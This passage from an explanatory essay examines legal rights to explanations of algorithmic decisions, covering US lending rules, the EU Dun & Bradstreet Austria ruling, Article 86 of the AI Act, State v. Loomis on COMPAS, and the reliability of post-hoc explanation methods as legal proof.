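Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and covers only automated tools that companies use for "consequential decisions", according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The change leaves discrimination to older statutes. The new law mainly requires transparency and documentation, and it gives consumers certain rights when a tool materially influences such a decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It takes effect on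 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

### Reasons for the person refused

A claim about a whole group does not explain why a particular applicant was refused. She may have a separate legal right to find out, but what she can learn depends on which law applies.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| US lending rules | Refusals of credit and some other unfavourable decisions | The main reasons the lender actually relied on |
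| EU data protection law | Important decisions that are fully automated | The procedure and principles applied to her data |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | Important decisions based on a listed high-risk system, including decisions that a person makes | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

American lenders must normally respond within 30 days and either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. They may not simply write that her score was too low. Under the official commentary, a lender that uses a points-based scorecard can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. If she got 10 points for length of employment where they averaged 30, and 18 for her debts where they averaged 20, length of employment is the main reason. A neural network has no points to compare, so the lender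 has to estimate each factor's influence with a post-hoc method.

The commentary requires lenders to give their actual reasons, even if the applicant cannot see how those reasons relate to repaying a loan. This is a causal account, whereas Babic and colleagues think that people are owed a justification. But the lender only has to name a factor, such as "length of employment", and does not have to say how or why it counted against the applicant.

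The main European ruling came from a dispute over a mobile phone contract. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. She asked the agency how it had reached this result. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but lawyers disagreed about what that meant. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, an adviser to the Court of Justice had argued in an earlier case that this included both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result.

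The Court ruled in February 2025 that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency might meet the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. It cannot refuse merely by calling the method a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the agency's interests against hers.

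This ruling does not ban opaque models, since an agency can give that kind of answer by rerunning a neural network. The Court required an explanation because people need one to contest a decision, which is close to Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy. But that kind of answer, like Leben's positive evidence, does not show whether the agency would have treated a man differently.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions, because it also applies when a loan officer makes the final choice based on a model's output. It is less clear about what she must explain. She could perhaps comply by saying that the model gave a high risk score and that she also considered the applicant's irregular income. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, which would require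 more than this.

The EU did not postpone this article, so it formally began to apply in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the listed uses as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so the phone customer would still have to rely on data protection law.

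### A secret score in a criminal court

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the secrecy of risk scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the owner of COMPAS would not disclose how it was calculated. He also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex.

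The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the score's inputs, since they came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. It accepted the use of sex as a factor because it made the predictions more accurate. That position is nearly the opposite of the European ruling on insurance, although Loomis had far more at stake than the price of a policy.

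The court barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. It also required any report containing a score to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest the tool may disproportionately rate minority defendants as high-risk, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

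These warnings cover accuracy, fairness and explanation, but they give a judge no way to correct a score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants cannot tell whether it has done so for a particular defendant, or by how much. Checking the inputs would not have shown Loomis whether COMPAS gave his age too much weight.

### Whether explanations can serve as proof

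Critics doubt that post-hoc explanations of opaque models are reliable enough for legal use. Fresz and colleagues compared what several areas of European law need from explanations, including data protection, product safety and the duties of company directors. They found that each area needs something different and that current methods do not fully meet any area's needs. The biggest weakness is that popular tools such as SHAP do not guarantee that an explanation matches the model. Some methods can also give different explanations for the same input. Using several methods may expose an error, but if they disagree, experts have no established way to decide which is right.

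At trial, the lender's expert could therefore present an explanation in which part-time work hardly mattered, while the claimant's expert presented one in which it mattered most. The lender would also have a reason to choose the method that made its decision look fairer, and research on fairwashing has shown that this is possible.

The women in the *Danfoss* case could rely on the pay figures alone, and a court can handle an opaque model in the same way if the claimant can get the figures. Pavlidis (2024) argues in *Unlocking the Black Box* that without clear explanations, authorities cannot ensure that companies comply with the law, and he calls explainability a precondition of fairness. The *Danfoss* ruling is a good reason to reject this as a general claim.

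Explanations matter more when people have a legal right to them. An American lender that reports the wrong reasons for a refusal has broken the rules even if the refusal was fair and accurate, so it needs an explanation method that is faithful to its model. The safest explanation here is a specific claim about what would have changed the outcome, because a court-appointed expert can check it by rerunning the model.

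The justification problem also arises in company law. Directors who rely on a model remain responsible for the decision and may have to compensate the company if they were careless. Fresz and colleagues report that many legal scholars see nothing wrong with relying on an opaque model if its results are correct and the company monitors it properly. Others think that a director who cannot explain a recommendation has no proper basis for following it. The scholars who accept opaque models are in effect reliabilists, but the duty they discuss is owed to the company and does not settle what the company owes to a person it turns down.
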